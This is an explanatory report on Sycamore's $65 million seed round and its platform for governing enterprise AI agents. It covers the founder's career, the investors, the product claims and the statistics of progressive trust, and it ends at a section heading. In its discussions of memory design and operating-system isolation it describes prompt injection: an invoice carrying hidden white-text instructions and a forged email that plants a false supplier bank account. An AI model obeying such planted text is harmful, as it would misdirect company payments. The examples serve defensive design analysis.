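# Sycamore's $65 million seed round and its platform for enterprise AI agents

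## What did Sycamore announce, and who is behind it?

Sycamore, a software company in Palo Alto, California, is building a platform on which large companies can run AI agents. In an AI agent, an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using other programs as tools. Sycamore's founder and chief executive, Sri Viswanath, was previously chief technology officer of Atlassian, which makes software for workplace teams, and then an investor at Coatue, a technology investment firm with more than $70 billion under management.

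On 30 March 2026 Sycamore announced it had raised $65 million in a seed round, usually a startup's first substantial sale of shares to professional investors. Coatue and Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round. Abstract Ventures, Dell Technologies Capital, 8VC, Fellows Fund and E14 Fund also invested, as did a group of wealthy individuals. Sycamore said it would use the money to hire engineers and applied AI staff, extend its work inside customers' businesses, and fund research on trust, memory and the coordination of many agents. It also said it was already working with Fortune 500 companies (the 500 largest in the United States by revenue) to deploy agents.

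Sycamore announced the round on Monday, March 30, 2026, the same day Axios published its exclusive, *Former Atlassian exec raises $65M for a secure AI agent operating system* (2026). Some accounts date the round to April. The announcement date doesn't establish when the investors signed, and Lightspeed's page on the company, *Sycamore*, gives only the years, with the founding in 2025 and the investment in 2026.

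### The terms

Suppose a supplier writes to a company to complain about an unpaid invoice. A conventional automated system follows steps set by a programmer. It finds the invoice number in the message, looks it up and sends back the invoice's status, but it gets stuck if the supplier mistyped the number. A clerk could instead paste the message into a chatbot, which would draft a polite reply but do nothing more. An agent might search the accounts by supplier and amount, find that the warehouse recorded a short delivery, write to the warehouse to check, and then, if it has permission, pay for the goods that did arrive.

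Nobody set that sequence in advance. This is why companies want agents, but it also makes them nervous, because an agent with access to payments can release the wrong one. A company with many agents therefore needs rules on what they may do, a way to enforce those rules, and records that show whether the agents followed them. People in the field call this governance. An agent platform is software for building, running, restricting and monitoring many agents in one organisation.

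Sycamore calls its platform an "agent operating system", by analogy with software such as Windows, which controls each program's access to a computer's files and devices. Other vendors give similar names to quite different products, so a buyer can't tell much from the label.

Enterprise software is software sold to organisations. Unlike an individual customer, a large company has thousands of users who are allowed to see different things, old systems that any new product must connect to, and a security department that can block a purchase.

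A lead investor negotiates a funding round's price and terms and usually invests the most money. The other investors mostly accept the price and terms the lead negotiated. An angel investor is a person who invests their own money in a startup, typically much less than a firm would.

### Viswanath's career

Viswanath has spent most of his career building software that other software runs on. According to Atlassian's *Sri Viswanath*, a conference biography from his time at the company, he led the development of open-source and business products at Sun Microsystems, which made servers and the software for them. He then ran engineering at Ning, a service for creating social networks, and helped sell it to the media company Glam. After that he was vice president of research and development for mobile computing at VMware, whose software lets one physical computer do the work of several. He holds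 master's degrees in management from Stanford and in computer science from Clemson, and has sat on the boards of the software companies SendGrid and Splunk.

After VMware, Viswanath spent three years as CTO of Groupon, the discount-voucher company. Atlassian hired him as its first CTO in January 2016, a month after going public. *Atlassian Hires Groupon Exec as New Tech Chief* (Clancy, 2016) reported that the company had until then left technical innovation mostly to its separate business units, and that Viswanath would oversee security, user identity management, mobile access, interface design and scalability across all its products. Atlassian's president, Jay Simons, told Clancy that the appointment marked a change of strategy. Simons is now one of Sycamore's angel investors.

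Viswanath stayed at Atlassian for six and a half years. When the company told shareholders in January 2022 that he was leaving, it said that since his arrival its customer count had grown from 54,000 to more than 226,000 and its cloud revenue had grown about thirteenfold. As CTO, he was only one of the people responsible for that growth, but he led the engineering needed to support it.

Viswanath has given two different figures for the size of the engineering team he had at Atlassian. In Sycamore's launch essay, *Why I'm Building the Operating System for the AI-Native Enterprise*, he wrote that the team grew from 800 people to nearly 4,000. But he told Julie Bort of TechCrunch, whose report the newsletter StrictlyVC carried, that he had "scaled the engineering org to 7,000+".

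Atlassian's January 2022 letter is fairly strong evidence for the essay's figure of 4,000 over the 7,000 in TechCrunch's quotation from Viswanath. The company had about 800 people in research and development when he joined, and nearly 4,000 worked under him six years later. Its entire staff was 7,388, so the 7,000 figure matches the whole company rather than the part he ran. Later hiring doesn't explain the difference. When Viswanath left at the end of June 2022, Atlassian had 8,813 employees, 1,425 more than in the January letter. Even if all of the additional employees had been engineers, the total under him would have been less than 5,500. Viswanath may have misspoken, or TechCrunch may have misquoted him.

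In July 2022 he moved to Coatue as a general partner, according to *Sri Viswanath*, his profile on The Org, a site that collects companies' organisation charts. Metacast's *#130 Coatue's General Partner, Atlassian's ex-CTO, Sri Viswanath* (2023), a podcast interview listing, adds that he led the firm's investments in private AI and enterprise companies. He gave up the full-time role in the autumn of 2025 to start Sycamore, so the company was roughly six months old at the time of the announcement, or a little older if he began before he left. Deepak Jeevankumar of Dell Technologies Capital, Dell's venture arm, wrote in *Sri Viswanath's Sycamore* (2026) that Fortune 500 companies were choosing to build with Sycamore "just months after the company's inception".

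### Atlassian's move to the cloud

In the launch essay Viswanath rests the case for Sycamore largely on one episode, the rebuilding of Atlassian's products for the cloud.

Atlassian's two main products are Jira, which programmers use to track tasks and bugs, and Confluence, which teams use to write and share documents. They date from 2002 and 2004, and Atlassian designed them to run on customers' own servers. When it later began hosting them itself, it gave each customer a separate copy. This worked at first. But the number of copies grew to tens of thousands, as Mike Tria, Atlassian's head of infrastructure, explained in SiliconANGLE's *The big shift* (2018), and Atlassian had to cap many of its cloud products at 2,000 users per customer. To update Jira, Atlassian first had to shut down the customer's copy. This took longer for bigger customers, and the biggest could be offline for days.

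The replacement was a single multi-tenant system, which serves every customer while keeping their data apart. Atlassian named the work Project Vertigo after a manager said the plan was giving them vertigo. The person who ran the programme later published an account of it on Atlassian's site. Engineers spent most of 2015 on experiments and groundwork, and everyone available joined them from March 2016. They moved everything specific to one customer (files, search indexes, user accounts, temporary data in memory) out of the applications and into external stores. They also built 15 new services around the applications, including a new login system.

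The worst possible failure was one customer seeing another's data, which people inside Atlassian called a "company-ending event". For well over a decade, developers had written the code to serve only one customer at a time, so a shortcut that was harmless in the old system could cause a leak in the new one. One developer took charge of finding leaks, partly by entering recognisable strings of text through the interface and then checking whether they turned up in the wrong places in the computer's memory.

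In the first migration, in December 2016, Atlassian moved 22 customers, chosen because they had used the products in the same undemanding way for years. Alarms would go off if any of them used a feature the new system still lacked, and Atlassian could return them to the old system with a single button, but none had to go back. The last customer moved a year later. By then about 78,000 customers were running on computers rented from Amazon, and Atlassian could release updates two or three times a week instead of about once, without taking anyone offline.

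Vertigo was already a year old when Viswanath arrived, but the programme's manager calls him the turning point because he brought the executive support and confidence the project needed before the company would commit everyone to it. The manager had estimated that the existing teams would need four or five years on their own. It took three years from the first experiments, or about two according to CIO Dive's summary of an interview with Viswanath. The record supports crediting him as the executive who got a very large and daunting engineering project finished, which is arguably more relevant than having started it for someone selling to big companies.

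He wrote in the essay that it taught him that "before you can scale any product, you have to build the platform beneath it". At Coatue he kept seeing companies build trial versions of agents and then get stuck, because they had no way to govern the agents or move them safely from demonstration to regular use. He says those companies are where Atlassian was in 2015, with something that works on a small scale but no solid platform beneath it. Sycamore proposes to supply that platform. He also says that trust took years to build into Atlassian's cloud, so Sycamore has built it in from the beginning.

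There is some truth to this. The services that Vertigo needed, such as one login system for everything and strict separation of data, closely resemble what a company needs before it lets agents work in its accounts. The cautious first migration is also similar to Sycamore's plan to let agents observe before they act.

But Atlassian's history fits the slogan less well than Viswanath suggests. The company sold its products to 54,000 customers and went public on its old architecture. It built the platform later, once it knew how customers used the software and which limits they were hitting. Viswanath could reply that he is talking about scaling a product rather than starting one, and that agents have already reached the point where such limits are a problem. Atlassian's experience can't show whether his customers are that far along.

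Atlassian's job was also easier in two respects. It was rebuilding its own code, which it could change at will, while Sycamore has to connect to systems that belong to its customers and other vendors. Vertigo would also be finished when Jira did on the new system what it had done on the old one, which anyone could check, whereas an agent that chooses its own steps has no old version to compare it with.

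Atlassian still had problems with the new platform in place. In April 2022, shortly before Viswanath left, an outage cut off 775 of its more than 200,000 cloud customers. Atlassian told shareholders that the outage was not a cyberattack and that it had restored service to all of them. One bad month in six years doesn't cancel the achievement, but it is relevant because Viswanath's pitch is reliability.

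### The investors and their ties

In the release, Thomas Laffont, a co-founder of Coatue, and Raviraj Jain, a partner at Lightspeed, spoke for the two lead investors. Coatue is Viswanath's former employer, and he told TechCrunch that the round "came together through long-standing relationships". The list of angel investors on Sycamore's website supports his account. Its 18 names are grouped below by what connects them to the company or its business.

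| Group | Angel investor | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Former Atlassian colleagues | Jay Simons | General partner at BOND, a venture firm; former president of Atlassian |
| | Anu Bharadwaj | Former president of Atlassian |
| Data and security companies | Ali Ghodsi | Chief executive of Databricks (data storage and analysis) |
| | Bipul Sinha | Chief executive of Rubrik (data backup and security) |
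| | Soham Majumdar | Co-founder of Rubrik and Wisdom AI |
| | Frederic Kerrest | Co-founder of Okta (login and identity software) |
| | BJ Jenkins | President of Palo Alto Networks (network security) |
| AI research | Bob McGrew | Former chief research officer of OpenAI |
| | Jerry Tworek | Former research scientist at OpenAI |
| | François Chollet | Co-founder of Ndea, an AI laboratory |
| | Mike Knoop | Co-founder of Ndea and of Zapier (workflow automation) |
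| | Abhinav Gupta | Co-founder of Skild AI (robotics) |
| | Deepak Pathak | Co-founder of Skild AI |
| Others | Lip-Bu Tan | Chief executive of Intel |
| | Sachin Katti | Works on computing infrastructure at OpenAI |
| | Nima Khajehnouri | Vice president of engineering at Meta |
| | John Nay | Founder of Norm AI |
| | Rajiv Gupta | Co-founder of Axiamatic |

Twelve of the 18 angels have ties to Lightspeed's portfolio or to one another. Five founded or run Databricks, Rubrik or Skild AI, which Lightspeed lists among its investments. Another three have worked at OpenAI, two founded Ndea together and two were presidents of Atlassian. Such ties are common among angel investors and not improper, but they mean the list does not represent 18 independent judgments of the product.

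The two investors from Atlassian probably know Viswanath best. Simons was the company's president when it hired him. The security and data executives know the market that Sycamore wants to enter, and their names may reassure cautious buyers. The amounts they each invested are not public.

In their reports on the round, TechCrunch and SiliconANGLE's *Sycamore raises $65M from Silicon Valley heavyweights to build governance layer* (2026) both incorrectly call Bob McGrew OpenAI's former chief scientist. He was its chief research officer, as Sycamore says.

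The second error matters more. Raising.fi's *Sycamore Labs Raises $65 Million in Seed Round* wrongly lists Databricks, OpenAI, Intel and Palo Alto Networks as investors. Executives of Databricks, Intel and Palo Alto Networks invested as individuals, as did current or former OpenAI employees, and Sycamore's release names none of the four companies as a participant. The mistake may have come from SiliconANGLE's coverage, which introduced the angel investors with their companies' formal names, such as "Databricks Inc." and "OpenAI Group PBC". Raising.fi's list uses the same names without the people, and both sources write "Intel" without "Corp."

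Dell Technologies Capital is the only investor in this round that belongs to a large technology company. The Raising.fi version would lead readers to think that four of the most important companies in computing had taken a stake in Sycamore. When a corporation invests, its staff have normally examined the startup, and a commercial partnership may follow. A chief executive who invests their own money commits the corporation to nothing.

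### What Sycamore did not disclose

Sycamore has not disclosed its valuation or what fraction of the company it sold, so the valuation can't be calculated from the size of the round. Selling a fifth of the shares for $65 million, for example, would imply a post-money valuation (the value of the whole company, including the new money) of $325 million, while selling a third would imply $195 million. Sycamore also has not said how much of the money came from each of the two lead investors and the other investors.

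Sycamore did not disclose its revenue either, or say whether it had any, and it named no customers. Viswanath told TechCrunch that some big enterprises were already on board but declined to identify them. In its recruiting material, Sycamore (2026) mentions work with "Fortune 100 companies", a narrower group than the Fortune 500 mentioned in the release. The number of customers and whether they pay are also unknown. There is no price list. Visitors to the company's website could ask for early access, which suggests that the product was not yet on general sale.

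Sycamore describes its team as researchers from Stanford and Cornell and engineers from Meta, Google, Atlassian and other technology companies, but it names only Viswanath in the release and on its main page. Fundable's *Sycamore*, an entry in a startup financing database, puts the staff at 11 to 50.

Most of this is normal for a startup of this age. Private companies have no duty to publish accounts, and large customers often forbid their suppliers to name them. But it means that almost all public information about Sycamore's business comes from Sycamore or from people who own part of it.

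No later funding round, change of chief executive or sale of the company appears to have become public by early December 2026. In June 2026, Fundable still listed only one round, for $65 million. This is weak evidence that no other round had taken place, since such databases depend on announcements and startups can wait months to announce a finished deal.

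## What is the product meant to do, and how much of it has been shown?

Sycamore has described its product in a launch essay, a press release and a handful of web pages, all short. In the essay, Viswanath presents the product mainly as a replacement for companies' existing business software. He argues that this software becomes outdated after release and comes with fifty features for a customer who needs five, and that companies then pay consultants to build on it and end up depending on them. The press release is mostly about keeping agents under control. The two accounts are compatible, since a company that lets software write more software will want good controls, but the essay describes a much bigger product.

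### The three components

Viswanath divides the product into three parts. He calls the innermost part the Agent Operating System, a name Sycamore also uses for the whole platform. He also calls this part the kernel, which in an ordinary operating system is the core program that controls the hardware. Sycamore's kernel is meant to watch every decision an agent makes, work out what is succeeding, and rewrite code to improve it while the system runs. Viswanath says Sycamore uses CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), the standard practice of automatically testing each change to a program before it reaches users.

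The Adaptive Factory produces the software. In the release, Sycamore says that users describe what they want in ordinary language and the platform generates agents, applications and connections to the company's existing systems. In the essay, Viswanath says he also wants the factory to identify the company's underlying problem and design a solution from scratch, which might not include an agent. This is a sensible goal, because companies often automate forms that nobody needs. But to decide that a form is unnecessary, you have to know why someone introduced it, and the reason may be an old lawsuit that isn't in any database.

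Collective Intelligence holds knowledge about the organisation, including its values and hierarchy. According to Viswanath's essay, the platform should always give a CEO and a marketing manager different answers to the same question. He presumably has access rights in mind, since a marketing manager shouldn't see everyone's salary. Taken literally, this rule would be a bad design, because both should get the same answer if they ask whether the company has paid an invoice.

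### One invoice through the five stages

Sycamore's release lists five stages in the life of an agent (discover, build, deploy, observe and evolve) but doesn't define them. "Discover" could mean finding work that agents might do, which would suit the essay, or finding agents that employees have already set up, which is closer to the wording in SiliconANGLE's report. The example below is invented and uses the first meaning. It shows what a platform would have to do at each stage to keep Sycamore's promises, but Sycamore's software may work differently.

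A furniture manufacturer receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month. Before paying, the company has to compare each invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. About 8,500 match exactly, and ordinary software pays them. Clerks handle the other 1,500. In one case, the company ordered 1,000 hinges at $4 each and the supplier invoiced $4,000, but the warehouse counted only 940. The company should pay $3,760 and ask about the other 60.

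At the discovery stage, the platform would go through the order, warehouse and payment records and find that the 1,500 mismatches take up most of the clerks' time. Because this requires reading a lot of data, the platform should not be able to change anything or access unrelated systems such as payroll. It should also record what it read and on whose authority. It would also find habits that nobody wrote down. Suppose the clerks always pay one supplier in full despite small shortages. The purchasing director may have agreed to this years ago, or the clerks may just be tired of arguing. The payment records look the same either way, so someone has to ask before the platform stores the habit as institutional knowledge.

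The finance manager then types a request to match invoices to orders and deliveries, pay the ones that agree, and ask someone about the rest. The platform would use this request to generate connections to the company's systems, a matching program, an agent to investigate mismatches, and a screen where clerks can answer the agent's questions. Building the connections is a large part of the work. In its job advertisement *Data Systems Engineer*, Sycamore calls connectors critical to its platform and mentions the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for linking AI models to outside data and tools.

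The request also leaves other questions open, such as whether a one-cent difference counts as agreement, or which price applies if the company renegotiated the contract after placing the order. If the new price is $3.80 and the agent checks only the order, it overpays by $188. A generated system has to settle such questions, so it should list its assumptions and have a named person approve them. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating the control of agents in companies, includes contract versions and approval routing in its checks on a purchasing agent.

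When deployed, the agent should get its own identity in the company's systems, so that nobody mistakes its actions for a clerk's. It may read orders and deliveries and write to the warehouse, but it may not edit suppliers' bank details. Anyone who can both change an account number and release a payment can steal, which is why accountants have long divided these powers among employees. A cap of $5,000 per payment would limit the damage from a single mistake. In a draft post, Sycamore writes that every agent starts by observing, moves on to recommending and acts by itself only after proving its judgment, an approach the company calls progressive trust. Here the agent would at first only compare its answers with the clerks' decisions. Whether a good record would then justify letting it pay is a separate question.

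While the agent works, the platform has to record which version of each document it read, what amount it proposed, who approved that amount and what the company paid. The agent's explanation is useful but can't replace that record, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any payment. With the full record, an auditor could find out a year later why the company paid $3,760 on an invoice for $4,000.

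After three months the clerks have overruled the agent 40 times, mostly because one warehouse records part-deliveries a day late. The platform could now propose that the agent wait a day before querying a shortage there. It should run old invoices through the new version to check that nothing else has changed, and keep the old version in case something has. But if clerks approve everything late on Friday afternoons, a system that treats approval as proof of correct work would wrongly learn that Friday's invoices are always right.

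### Four levels of memory

The lesson about late records is correct for one warehouse and may be wrong for the others. The manufacturer also wouldn't want its competitors to benefit from everything an agent learns about its suppliers. So a platform whose agents learn from experience needs to limit where each lesson is used.

Preview copies of Sycamore's website contain a few lines about a design for handling stored knowledge. Sycamore describes four levels (platform, company, project and personal), each isolated from the others. It says knowledge moves up only through "explicit promotion", rules apply downwards, and customer data never crosses boundaries. The text is a teaser for an article, next to a second teaser that is obviously filler, and it doesn't use the word "memory". Sycamore's research page, *Pushing the frontier of enterprise AI*, lists long-term memory as a topic but doesn't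 mention the four levels, so they are best read as a plan.

One advantage of this plan is that the note about late records would stay in one warehouse's project, and one clerk's preferences would stay personal. Another is that an attack would spread less. For example, a forged email might convince the agent that the hinge supplier has a new bank account. If all the company's agents shared one memory, any of them might act on this. With separate levels, the false note would stay in one project until someone promoted it, which would give that person a chance to check it. And if the company forbade agents to change bank details, no project could allow it.

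Sycamore doesn't say who promotes the lessons. Hundreds of agents could produce more lessons in a day than people can review, and reviewers who fall behind tend to approve things without reading them. If an agent reviews the lessons instead, it might also accept the forged account number as real.

Promoting knowledge could also remove its protection. Suppose the purchasing project has a rule that only buyers may see negotiated prices, and someone promotes a useful note that mentions the $3.80. If rules only apply downwards, the project's rule no longer covers the note once it is at company level. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes an alternative, designed for software development, that attaches the rules to each unit of knowledge. A workflow that combines several units inherits all their rules, so the price would stay restricted wherever it was used.

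The paper calls the resulting governance "safe by construction", which seems too strong. One unit might tell an agent how to read suppliers' emails and another how to update suppliers' records. Each is harmless alone, but together they let a forged email change the bank account listed for a supplier. Neither unit's author had an obvious reason to write a rule against that. Sycamore would probably need both kinds of rule, and someone to consider how units combine.

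When a company promotes a note that turns out to be wrong, as will sometimes happen, it needs to find everything the note affected. *ContextNest* (2026) is a design for controlling what agents may read. It tracks which documents and versions are eligible and who is responsible for them, and keeps an audit record of their use. With that record, the manufacturer could trace a bad note to the payments that relied on it. Sycamore's brief description doesn't cover how to trace the effects of a bad note.

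The platform level is the most sensitive, because it apparently sits above all of Sycamore's customers. The company says its agents capture institutional knowledge "across deployments", which may mean within one customer or between several. If data never passes between customers, only general lessons could be shared between them, such as searching for an invoice by amount when its number contains a typo. But these lessons come from customers' data and can be hard to distinguish from it. For example, if only one of Sycamore's customers buys hinges, "Hinge suppliers will usually accept a 5% price cut" reveals the deal that customer got, even though it names no one.

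### How far the operating-system comparison goes

People compared agent platforms to operating systems before Sycamore existed. According to Eclipse LMOS's *About Us*, developers at Deutsche Telekom began a "Large Model Operating System" in October 2023 to run, maintain and connect the company's agents.

The best-known academic operating system for agents is *AIOS*, published in 2024 by Mei and colleagues at Rutgers University. They treated agents sharing one language model like programs sharing one processor. Their kernel queues the agents' requests, saves the half-finished state of one so that another can run, manages memory and storage, and controls access to tools. In their tests, this made agents run up to 2.1 times as fast. Sharing an expensive machine efficiently was also a main job of early operating systems. Sycamore's customers worry instead about agents making mistakes, such as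 paying the wrong invoice.

By November 2026 the comparison was familiar enough to be the subject of a keynote for software developers, QCon San Francisco's *The Harness Is the New Operating System* (2026). A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, permissions and stored information, and tests its work. A UC Irvine talk, *The Autonomic Journey from Expert Systems to Enterprise General Intelligence*, extends the idea to whole companies. In that version, people state what they want in plain language instead of using graphical interfaces, and specialised agents for personnel, IT and legal work take the place of running programs.

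The comparison with an operating system holds best for isolation. An operating system stops one program from reading another's memory, and a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code) can do the same for an agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) sets a higher standard, requiring that sensitive work stay private even if an attacker controls the cloud computers it runs on, and that the company be able to verify which model, tools and other agents contributed to a result.

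But isolation doesn't protect an agent from harmful instructions in what it reads. A conventional computer can mark part of its memory as data, and the processor then won't run anything stored there as a program, but a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. The hinge supplier could add an instruction to its invoice, in white print on a white background, to approve the full $4,000. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A sandbox can't keep the invoice out, because the agent has to read invoices to do its job.

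An operating system's approach to permissions only partly works for agents. An operating system checks whether a program may write to a file, but not whether the contents are true. An agent platform can likewise keep the invoice agent out of payroll. But the agent needs permission to make payments, and a $5,000 cap wouldn't stop it from paying $4,000 on a $3,760 invoice. Customers would certainly blame Sycamore for that error, even though nobody blames Windows for a wrong figure in a spreadsheet.

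Lightspeed describes Sycamore's product as a way to deploy agents across a company's existing systems, most of which other vendors made. The platform can restrict the agents that go through it, but if an employee gives some other agent a password to the accounts, that agent bypasses the platform. Windows, by contrast, controls the whole machine, so an ordinary program has to go through it to reach the disk.

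Scheduling is harder for agents than for programs. An operating system can pause a program and resume it at the same point, usually with no effect on the result. If a platform pauses the invoice agent on Friday, after it has read the warehouse record, the missing 60 hinges may arrive before it resumes on Monday, and the record it read would be out of date. Two agents could also find the same unpaid invoice and both pay it.

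Databases deal with such clashes through transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. Many also use multi-version concurrency control, which shows each user a consistent snapshot while others make changes. Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, argue that this method won't transfer directly to a lakehouse, a type of store where companies keep and analyse large amounts of data, because storage and computing are separate there and people write the programs in several languages. Their solution is to rebuild the isolation for that setting in Bauplan, the product of the company where two of them work. Even a perfect version would cover only data that software can restore. Restoring a database wouldn't let the manufacturer reverse a payment or withdraw an email already sent to the supplier.

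A computer's memory returns exactly what a program stored in it, but an agent's memory may not, because its model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. On a long task, the harness has to summarise older material to make room, which developers call compaction. The summary might leave out that the warehouse counted 940 hinges. In *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF*, Wang and Akella (2026) had Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model build a social network server with room for 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time. Whether it finished depended on when compaction happened. They ran each setup only once, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

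Wang and Akella's solution borrows more from operating systems than most work described as an operating system for agents. Linux's eBPF feature lets users load small programs into the kernel once a verifier has checked that they are safe. In Wang and Akella's harness, agents write policies for their own execution, such as how to handle compaction, and a verifier must prove that each policy obeys the specified rules before it loads. Viswanath, whose kernel is meant to rewrite software as it runs, mentions only tests. Tests cover the cases someone thought of, while a proof covers all cases, but only for rules that someone can state exactly. Those could include "Never write to the table of bank details" but probably not "Pay only what we owe".

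Agents need much fuller logs than ordinary programs. An engineer can often rerun an ordinary program on the same input and watch it make the same mistake, so a short log is enough. An agent may do something different the second time, so the log has to include everything the agent read. For the invoice agent, that includes negotiated prices and suppliers' bank details, so the company has to protect the log too.

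### What outsiders can check

Sycamore's *Bug Bounty Program* is the best public sign that the company has real software, since a company without any would have little reason to write one. It invites outside researchers to report security flaws in the platform, including a product called Sycamore Forge. It covers login systems, sandboxes, the environments where agents run and the systems that monitor them. However, most of the flaws it lists could occur in any web application, and it doesn't mention prompt injection, though a line about "equivalent injection flaws" might cover it. Researchers may publish a flaw only with Sycamore's written approval, so the absence of published flaws is weak evidence that the platform is secure.

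Another Sycamore job advertisement, *Ops/Systems Engineer*, names SyCloud, the managed cloud service on which customers' agents run, and lists designing for multi-tenant isolation among the engineer's duties. In the release, Sycamore says that every operation is isolated "from the start". Both can be true, since Sycamore could give each customer a separate copy of the software for now, as Atlassian did before Project Vertigo, and engineers at any cloud service keep working on isolation. But a buyer who had read only the release would probably think this work was further along than the advertisement suggests.

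The company's own writing gives more reason for doubt. On a preview of its home page, Sycamore presents the "progressive trust system" as the product's first feature, but further down, in the text for job applicants, it lists "how agents earn trust" among the problems "that don't have answers yet". In the draft post, Sycamore says of the missing infrastructure, "We built it", but a few paragraphs later says it has raised $65 million "to make this real". Most startups have this problem to some extent, because they need to offer customers a finished product while attracting researchers who want an unsolved problem. The version for applicants is probably closer to the truth, since Sycamore has no sales reason to say that a main feature is unsolved.

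In about May 2026, Sycamore's index of its website listed seven main pages, one blog post and one press release. It listed no page for documentation, demonstrations or customers. Sycamore may give customers documentation privately, but an operating system is useful largely because outsiders can write programs for it, and they need documentation to do that.

Viswanath writes in the essay that Sycamore is working with Fortune 500 companies as design partners "to deploy autonomous AI agents in production". Design partners are early customers that help shape an unfinished product, often on special terms. Production means regular use on real work and real data, rather than a limited trial. SiliconANGLE reported on the same day that, according to Viswanath, the funding would let Sycamore start moving its agents "out of the lab and into production", though this is the reporter's paraphrase and may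 be imprecise. The essay also mentions feedback from "early deployments", so customers were probably using something. These statements would all be consistent with a few companies trying early versions, with production as the goal. So would Jeevankumar's remark about Fortune 500 companies, though his firm owns part of Sycamore. No customer appears to have identified itself publicly by early December 2026, eight months after the announcement.

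It's also unclear how much of the work at these customers the Adaptive Factory does and how much Sycamore's engineers do, because there is no public demonstration of the platform turning a plain-language request into a working system. In *Applied AI Engineer*, Sycamore advertises for four engineers to join customers' teams, build solutions on the platform and "bridge the gap" between what the platform can do and what customers need. Many enterprise software companies start this way, and it is a good way to learn what to build, though it is also fairly close to the consulting that Viswanath criticises in the essay.

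A draft of Sycamore's *Press Kit* puts the team at about ten people, but the draft has problems. It dates the founding to 2024, while Lightspeed gives 2025, and it lists a "Former Chief Scientist of OpenAI" among the angel investors. TechCrunch and SiliconANGLE made the same mistake about Bob McGrew, and may have got it from Sycamore. If the figure of ten is roughly right, the four new engineers would enlarge the company by 40%. Ten good engineers can build an impressive early version, especially if their own agents work through the night, as Viswanath says they do. But it would be surprising if they had finished all five stages while also supporting several of the largest companies in the United States.

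The preview home page also says "SOC Type II Compliant, GDPR". SOC reports are outside accountants' reports on a supplier's controls, and software buyers usually ask for SOC 2. A Type II report covers how well the controls worked over a period, typically three to twelve months. It is just possible for a company as young as Sycamore to have had one by its launch. GDPR is the European Union's data protection law, which a company handling Europeans' data must obey whether or not it advertises compliance.

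It is unclear which SOC report the line refers to, and the line appears three times in a row, possibly as filler. No audit report for Sycamore Labs appears to be public, but that isn't strong evidence against the claim, because suppliers normally share these reports with customers in confidence. A serious buyer could settle the matter by asking for the report.

Sycamore's research output is easier to judge, because researchers publish papers. Its research page lists six topics, including agent safety, coordination between agents and progressive trust, but no papers. In its job advertisement *Research Scientist*, Sycamore tells applicants that they will publish. No paper identifiable as the company's seems to have appeared by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence against a company this young, since a convincing study of how agents earn trust would need months of records from agents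 doing real work.

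## Can an agent earn autonomy through a record of good work?

Under progressive trust, an agent moves from observing to recommending, and then to acting without asking, if its work at each stage is good enough. In its draft post, Sycamore contrasts this with agents that "start with full autonomy and hope for the best".

Sycamore hasn't said how good an agent's record must be, who judges its work, or whether it can lose autonomy it has earned. A company could follow the rule by giving an agent more autonomy after it handles ten invoices well, or after 10,000.

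Graded scales of automation are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role. The furniture manufacturer's clerk would have a different role in handling the $4,000 hinge invoice at each level.

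| Level | User's role | The hinge invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk investigates, and the agent looks things up when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide the work, and the clerk can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent investigates and asks the clerk for advice, such as whether this supplier tends to dispute the count |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works out that the company owes $3,760, and the clerk only approves the payment |
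| 5 | Observer | The agent pays, and the clerk can read the log or switch the agent off |

The word "observe" could confuse readers, because it describes what the agent does at the bottom of Sycamore's scale and what the user does at the top of this one. Sycamore's final stage could be level 4, if a clerk still approves the larger payments, or level 5, if nobody approves anything. A buyer should ask which it is, because a level 5 agent needs a much better record.

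Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone on simple work. I think this usefully corrects the idea that agents "earn" autonomy.

A good record is one reason to give an agent autonomy, but a manager also has to consider how much harm a mistake could do, and a record without mistakes contains little information about that.

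### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and each task is independent of the others. It gets any one task right with probability 1 − p, so it gets n in a row right with probability (1 − p)^n. An unreliable agent is unlikely to manage a long clean run, which makes a clean run evidence against high values of p. By convention, statisticians reject any value that would produce such a record less than one time in 20. The highest value they can't reject is the solution of

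(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

An agent that has handled 300 invoices without a mistake may still fail 1% of the time, which would mean ten failures a day at 1,000 tasks a day. It may also be nearly perfect, since a nearly perfect agent could have the same record. If it made one mistake in the 300, the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 1.6%.

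A company needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If a person takes five minutes to check each run, checking them all takes 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. The furniture manufacturer has 1,500 mismatched invoices a month, so it would take two months to reach 3,000 runs.

Good agents will often fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tasks without a mistake. A company could allow one mistake, but it would then need about 4,750 tasks to support the same conclusion.

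When the counting starts also matters. Suppose a platform promotes an agent after 300 clean runs in a row and restarts the count after each mistake. An agent that fails 1% of the time will reach 300 after about 1,900 tasks on average, which takes about two days at 1,000 tasks a day. A sound test fixes the number of tasks in advance and counts every failure.

The best argument for progressive trust is that the clerks make mistakes too. If they get 2% of mismatched invoices wrong, 150 clean runs are enough to show that the agent is probably no worse. A company that insists on an error rate of 0.1% would hold the agent to a standard its own staff don't meet. But a company can't make this comparison without knowing its clerks' error rate, and many have probably never measured it.

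Better models will make fewer mistakes, but a company that wants to show an error rate below 0.01% will still need 30,000 clean runs.

### Agents that do the same task twice

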